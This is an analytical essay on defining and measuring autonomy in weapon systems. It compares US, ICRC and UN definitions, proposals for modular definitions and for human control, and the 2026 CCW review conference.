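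Giving a level without naming its scale is riskier for weapons because the scales disagree. At level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer suggests one action and leaves the person to carry it out. At level 4 of a scale for AI agents in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the system does all tasks by itself in certain circumstances. A minister told that a weapon is "at level 4" could understand either. Lundgren and Wood offer a reasonable compromise, a template for definitions with blanks for the level and the functions it applies to, but whoever fills it in still has to name the scale.

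### Two machines that change places

Suppose testers compare a recognition aid with a defensive gun. Each score below is the share of tests in which the machine performed that stage to the required standard without help. The figures are invented. The gun does badly at analysis because the tests include friendly aircraft, which it can't tell from threats.

| | Sensing | Analysis | Decision | Action |
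|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition aid | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Defensive gun | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

To get one number, the testers can multiply each score by a weight and add the results, with weights that sum to 1. With equal weights of 0.25, the aid gets 0.53 and the gun 0.70, so the gun appears more self-sufficient. If sensing and analysis have weights of 0.4 each and decision and action 0.1 each, the result is

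aid: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.75

gun: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.58.

The aid now ranks higher, although neither machine has changed. If sensing and analysis have equal weight, and the two later stages also have equal weight, the order switches when the first two together have about 65 percent of the total.

The tests can't determine the weights, because the weights depend on what someone cares about. An intelligence unit with too much video would emphasise the early stages, while a ship's captain would emphasise the later ones. Lundgren and Wood point out that a machine tracking a target that a person has found is much less worrying than a machine finding the target itself, so a regulator might weight finding even more heavily.

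A commander who needs a machine to run the entire loop alone shouldn't use a weighted average, because good sensing can't make up for an inability to fire. If the four scores can be multiplied given how the tests were run, the aid would complete about 2 percent of its attempts and the gun about 19 percent, so the gun is clearly better for this purpose but still not good enough.

Some comparisons don't depend on weights. If engineers improve the gun's scores to 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the new gun scores at least as high as the old one at every stage and higher at two, so it will rank at least as high whatever weights the testers choose. Mathematicians call this a partial order, meaning that some pairs have a definite ranking and others, such as the aid and either gun, do not.

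Many pairs of machines may have no ranking, because neither leads at all four stages. If the two machines' scores were random and independent, the chance that one led at every stage would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, or one in eight. Real scores are probably not independent, since a richer manufacturer may build both better sensors and better motors, so more than one in eight pairs would have a ranking. Anyone ranking weapons by autonomy would still have to order many pairs arbitrarily.

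### Freedom as a separate rating

The four scores describe only self-sufficiency. An autonomy profile adds a fifth rating for self-direction, which might run from 0, if a person has to choose every target, towards 1 as people leave more of the choice to the system. The recognition aid would get 0 because it has no authority to use force. The gun would get 0 on standby and perhaps 0.6 in automatic mode, although its four ability scores would be the same in both. A profile therefore needs to include its date, the orders in force and the test conditions.

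Averaging the fifth rating, for freedom, with the ability ratings would hide any mismatch between freedom and ability. Suppose one machine scores 0.9 for ability at every stage and 0.1 for freedom, while another scores 0.1 for ability at every stage and 0.9 for freedom. If ability and freedom count equally, both average 0.5, although the first machine's scores suggest under-reliance and the second's suggest over-trust.

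A single figure for self-direction has the same weakness on a smaller scale. One weapon may be free to choose among 40 radars for ten minutes, and another among five radars for three hours. Which has more freedom depends on how one weighs the number of targets against the time. It is safer to state next to the rating which targets the weapon may attack, in what area and for how long, and who can stop the attack. The rating should also reflect the freedom the weapon has in practice, not only what the rules say.

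### Whether a person chose this target

A critic could accept these profiles and still think that they miss the point. When a weapon hits a lorry, either somebody chose that lorry or nobody did, and nobody can have 60 percent chosen it. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) distinguishes autonomous weapons in much this way. With a homing missile, a person decides that "this particular target" will be attacked, whereas with an autonomous weapon the machine does so. The objection then runs:

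1. In every attack, either a person chose the particular target or no person did.
2. A weapon is autonomous if no person chose the particular target, and not otherwise.
3. Therefore, autonomy is all or nothing.

The critic is right that a person's choice is special, because it means someone has considered the particular target. When measured in bits, the difference is between zero and more than zero.

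Whether a person chooses the particular target is an important yes-or-no question, but weapons for which the answer is no can still differ in autonomy. Similarly, a man is either in debt or not, yet owing ten pounds is very different from owing a million. Nobody chooses the particular target when a weapon selects from two radars in a square mile, or from 40 in an area the size of a county, but the second weapon has far more freedom. The critic's question also leaves out ability, so the answer is the same for a weapon that recognises radars reliably and one that often hits other buildings by mistake.

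The second premise is best understood as a definition of a class of weapons. A definition can have a sharp boundary even if the things it covers differ by degree, as the definition of "adult" does. The CNAS presentation opens with the question of how much autonomy there should be, and separates supervised weapons from those that nobody can stop. It evidently doesn't treat a yes-or-no test for one task as a complete account of autonomy. Whether law can use such a test is a separate question.

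The critic's test also doesn't always draw a sharp line. In the cases of the CBU-105's group of vehicles, the tank lost behind a barn and the software's shortlist of four, a person chose something, but it is debatable whether they chose the particular target. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, an officer approved each man by name, so by the critic's test those strikes might involve no autonomy at all, however brief the review.

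## Drawing a legal line on a continuum

The law often draws a sharp line across something that changes gradually. A car becomes more dangerous with every extra mile an hour, with no special jump at 30, but a town can still set its speed limit there. Drivers then know in advance what they may do, and the police have something to measure. The limit sometimes catches a safe driver, such as one doing 32 on an empty road at dawn, and misses a dangerous one, such as one doing 29 past a school in thick fog. Many places therefore also have a vaguer rule against dangerous driving, which deals better with cases like the second but is harder to enforce.

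An inspector or a court should be able to check which side of a legal threshold a weapon falls on. This is hard with demanding definitions, such as the old British one, which required a weapon to understand a commander's intent. The threshold should also be hard to evade. If having an operator press a button every four seconds exempted a weapon from the law, manufacturers would add a button to avoid regulation. The threshold should also fall close to a moral or legal difference, such as whether anyone considered what the weapon was about to hit.

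These requirements can conflict. Outsiders can easily check whether a weapon has an approval button, but the button may make no difference to what the weapon hits. It matters far more whether the person pressing it could have refused, which outsiders can rarely check.

### The American directive

The United States has had a written definition of autonomous weapon systems since 2012. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The full definition, which Lundgren and Wood reproduce, expressly includes systems that operators supervise and can override.

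The 2012 version of the directive said "a human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Dropping "human" changes little because, as the legal scholar Sari (2026) points out, the directive defines an operator as a person.

The directive also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This category includes most fire-and-forget missiles. The directive does not cover mines, unarmed platforms or cyber weapons.

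Crossing the line doesn't make a weapon illegal. The directive binds only the Pentagon and, as Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 version came out, prohibits no particular weapon. All the weapons it covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the American government says that what is "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation. For some weapons, three senior officials must also approve before formal development starts, and three must approve again before the weapon reaches the troops. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

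The directive's wording may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. That deadline passed on 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also from 2026, describes the update as pending and says that people routinely mix up the directive's categories. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the new version, so the January 2023 wording is the safest to use.

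### Critical functions and the UN group's wording

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws its line in almost the same place, at autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. In 2014 its list also included acquiring and tracking them. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting*, a report on a March 2016 meeting, explains why the ICRC uses the term. The ICRC wanted states to limit autonomy in weapons, and thought that experience with existing weapons could show where the limits should go. The term keeps the discussion on the use of force and leaves out functions such as driving.

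The Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote in March that no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons was in use internationally. Six months later, a group of governmental experts that meets under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced something close to one. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the group characterises these weapons as "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The weapon must do this "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

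The adopted wording may differ slightly from this quotation. Lundgren and Wood cite the group's report by its title, but a July draft already had the same title. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further suggestions from the group's chair on the quoted paragraph, dated 31 August, and a revised draft dated 3 September.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128. The characterisation is part of the group's set of elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", so the elements could end up in a treaty, a voluntary code or neither. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group recommended that the treaty's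 members consider and endorse the elements at their conference in November.

The wording therefore has diplomatic weight but no legal force of its own. Türkiye joined the consensus but said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards and that the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty. Austria, which wants a treaty, also joined but complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs.

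### What the definitions cover and leave out

All three texts are based on the decision and action stages of the targeting loop, since selecting a target is part of decision and engaging or attacking it is part of action. The UN group's text adds the analysis stage by including "identifying". None mentions sensing, presumably because a weapon can't identify or select anything without it. They also leave out checking the result, so a gun that can detect when it has destroyed a missile is in the same class as a drone that can't detect whether it hit its target.

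The definitions cover self-sufficiency only through the word "can" or "capable" and set no standard of performance, so even a weapon that selected and engaged targets at random could meet them. Taken literally, "can" also covers weapons that are able to fire by themselves but whose crews have not allowed them to. The Phalanx on the frigate Stark, which was on standby, would therefore count as an autonomous weapon. That result is reasonable for a law about what armies may build or buy, but poor for a law about how they fight.

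Of the decisions in an attack, only the choice of the particular target matters for these definitions. A weapon can still count as autonomous if people set its goal and describe its targets. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as attacking on the basis of sensor data and "predefined target characteristics", so the person who activates one may not know what it will hit, or when and where. But if a commander picks out one lorry and lets a drone choose when to attack it, the drone probably falls outside all three definitions, even though leaving the timing to the drone could be dangerous.

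The size of the search area and the length of the search make no difference either. Suppose that four civilian lorries an hour drive into a search area, and that a loitering munition has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each one for a target, independently of the others. In half an hour it meets two lorries, and the chance that it attacks one of them is

1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.04.

In nine hours it meets 36, and the chance is

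1 − 0.98<sup>36</sup> ≈ 0.52.

Both flights fall in the same class under all the definitions, although the long one is about thirteen times as likely to kill a lorry driver by mistake.

This is not a serious fault, because the definitions only determine which weapons the other rules apply to, and those rules can impose duties that depend on degree. The American directive requires testing to ensure that a weapon completes its engagements within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions, and otherwise stops or asks for more input. The UN group's July draft would have prohibited the use of these weapons where users couldn't anticipate and limit the effects as the law of armed conflict requires, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would also have required testing in realistic and varied surroundings.

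Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* shows that several delegations understood the UN wording in this way. France wanted the characterisation to "remain wide reaching", and others stressed that a weapon could fall within it without being illegal. This seems right to me only in part—

a wide definition does little harm when the duties behind it vary by degree, but anything outside the definition escapes those duties as well.

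### Four cases

| Case | American directive | Critical functions | UN group's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Arguably fits the definition, but the directive excludes mines | Inside, if a pressure plate can "select" | Doubtful, since a pressure plate hardly identifies anything |
| Point-defence gun in automatic mode | Autonomous and operator-supervised | Inside | Inside, if its fire counts as resulting in loss of life |
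| Drone homing on a target that a person chose | Semi-autonomous | Outside, because a person selects | Outside, because a person identifies and selects |
| Software that recommends targets | Outside, because it isn't a weapon | Outside, because people select and attack | Outside, because people select and attack |

Whether a landmine counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what "select" means. Lundgren and Wood say that mines fit the broad definition, since nobody intervenes between arming the mine and the explosion. The United States avoids the question by excluding mines. The exclusion makes some practical sense because mines already have their own law, but it has nothing to do with how autonomous they are.

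The gun raises a problem with "loss of life". The phrase excludes almost nothing if it covers any weapon whose fire could kill someone. Lundgren and Wood point out that even debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town. But if it covers only weapons that do kill, nobody can classify a gun until it has fired. The problem is partly a result of diplomacy. China, India, Israel, Russia, the United States and others insisted on keeping "lethal" because it is in the group's mandate, so the drafters had to define it.

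The homing drone is the clearest case until it loses its lock and picks up a different tank of the same model. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons also has an unclear boundary, because an operator may select a "specific target group". Eight vehicles parked together are plainly a group, and a column of 200 spread over ten miles of road might be one too, although nobody could have looked at each vehicle.

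Recommendation software is the most troubling case, because all three texts exclude it however much it influences the decision. Under these definitions, an officer who approves a machine's choice after 20 seconds has selected the target. CSIS proposes changing the definition so that the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, counts as a weapon system in its own right. That would cover the software, but it might also cover satellites, maps and the staff who keep target lists. A definition that includes most of an army's computers would be hard to apply.

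The same weakness makes the definitions easy to evade. The UN group joined its three verbs with "and", so a weapon falls outside the wording if a person does any one of the three. A manufacturer could let the software find a tank and aim at it, then have an operator press "confirm tank". The weapon would fall outside the class only if a quick press counts as intervention. The definitions capture formal self-direction fairly well, but to capture effective self-direction they would need to specify what a person must know and be able to do before their approval counts.

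### A base definition with modules

Lundgren and Wood accept most of the American definition but object that it is too broad. Taken literally, it covers the propaganda chatbot, dogs trained to attack, the "bat bombs" that American researchers worked on in the Second World War, and even human soldiers, who can select and engage targets without further intervention.

Their replacement starts by defining autonomous weapon systems as machine-based weapon systems that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input" after activation. "Machine-based" excludes dogs and soldiers, and "if properly functioning" keeps broken weapons within the definition.

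Drafters then add modules to suit their purpose. The main modules cover the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, whether the designers meant the weapon to be lethal, and whether it attacks people or objects. Others cover movement, swarming, explosive force, electronic warfare, cyber attacks and propaganda. For a rule about guns on ships, for example, a drafter could write "machine-based anti-materiel weapon systems, fixed to a vessel, that can find, track and engage incoming missiles". For a rule against machines that find and attack people, the drafter would write "anti-personnel" instead, and the two kinds of weapon could then be regulated differently.

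Some objections to the broad definition are weak. No court would read a directive about weapons as applying to infantrymen. Breadth also isn't a defect if meeting the definition only subjects a weapon to further rules, and Lundgren and Wood themselves think a broad definition may be useful for the most basic norms.

The schema's bigger problem is that a treaty has to settle on particular modules, and states that disagree about the definition will disagree about the modules too. A government with many loitering munitions could argue for a module that excludes them. The base definition also counts any human input at the time of the attack, even a four-second approval, so it has the same gap as the definitions it improves on. However, the modules do require negotiators to state which weapons they want to exempt. An autonomy profile could supply the information needed to fill in the modules,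 but it can't determine which weapons deserve stricter rules.

### Settling what control is owed

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose instead that states settle how much control people must exercise over a weapon, whatever it is called. They think attempts to define autonomous weapons have been either too narrow, like the old British definition, or too broad, like the American one. They treat the American definition as a necessary but not sufficient condition for the kind of autonomy that raises concern.

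On their account, a person has three jobs. The first is to act as a fail-safe, catching mistakes that a machine would make and a trained soldier wouldn't, such as misidentifying a school bus. The second is to be someone a court can hold responsible. The third is to ensure that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes decisions about human life. They reject a single standard for all weapons because the amount of control a person needs to do these jobs varies by weapon. As a cautious default, they propose a high level of human control over selecting and engaging targets. States could allow less only for specific weapons and uses, by international agreement, after finding by consensus that people could still do all three jobs.

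A missile-defence gun would be an obvious candidate for an exception. The homing drone might already meet the default, since its pilot has seen and chosen the target. A landmine would almost certainly fail it. The proposal is about weapons, but its reasoning also applies to recommendation software, because an officer who checks only whether a target is male is a weak fail-safe. In this respect, the proposal comes closer to the real moral difference than any of the definitions do.

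However, human control is also a matter of degree, so the law still has to draw a line somewhere. Ten seconds with a clear video may be enough for one target, while an hour with a poor intelligence file may be too little for another. The scholar Heather Roff, whom Lundgren and Wood quote, calls "meaningful human control" a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table. The phrase's vagueness helps negotiations because almost everyone can agree to it, but it doesn't help a judge decide how much control is enough.

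Countries may find the rule about exceptions even harder to accept. Navies already rely on guns that fire by themselves. If each exception needs consensus, one hostile government could refuse to exempt a rival's ships. Countries that own such guns therefore have a strong reason to reject the default. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing on the default and a first list of exceptions together.

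### Geneva in November 2026

The convention's members had the expert group's report when they met in Geneva for their seventh review conference. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). After five days, the conference instead gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force. A News reports that a binding protocol remains possible.

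Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference agreed on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

The ICRC said it regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. It had supported the UN group's characterisation in August as "workable and principled", so it mainly disagrees with the rules that follow. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and on those that target people directly. It doubts that such weapons could often avoid attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

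For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but not when it takes people home in the afternoon. A tank doesn't return to civilian use like this. These limits have some advantages as a legal threshold, because an inspector can check a target library for buses more easily than they can assess a commander's state of mind, and because the limits roughly separate objects whose type indicates their legal status from those whose status depends on use. They wouldn't solve the whole problem, since a tank's crew can still surrender.

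Many states support a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them members of the convention. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. Those 163 states may not all accept the same definition or want the instrument to be binding.

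The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which Yeni Şafak cites. Russia had argued in September that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that it had heard no convincing case for new restrictions, and that the weapons could even reduce harm. It also said that human control was important, but that each state should decide what form it takes. Such a rule would leave outsiders nothing to check. The American position in Geneva fits the country's own directive, which relies on internal review instead of prohibitions. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) describes.

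The convention works by consensus, so either country can stop the new instrument from becoming binding. Human Rights Watch suggested in 2021 that willing states write a treaty outside the convention, as states had done for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They could choose a stricter line, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and those with the most advanced autonomous weapons might well stay out.
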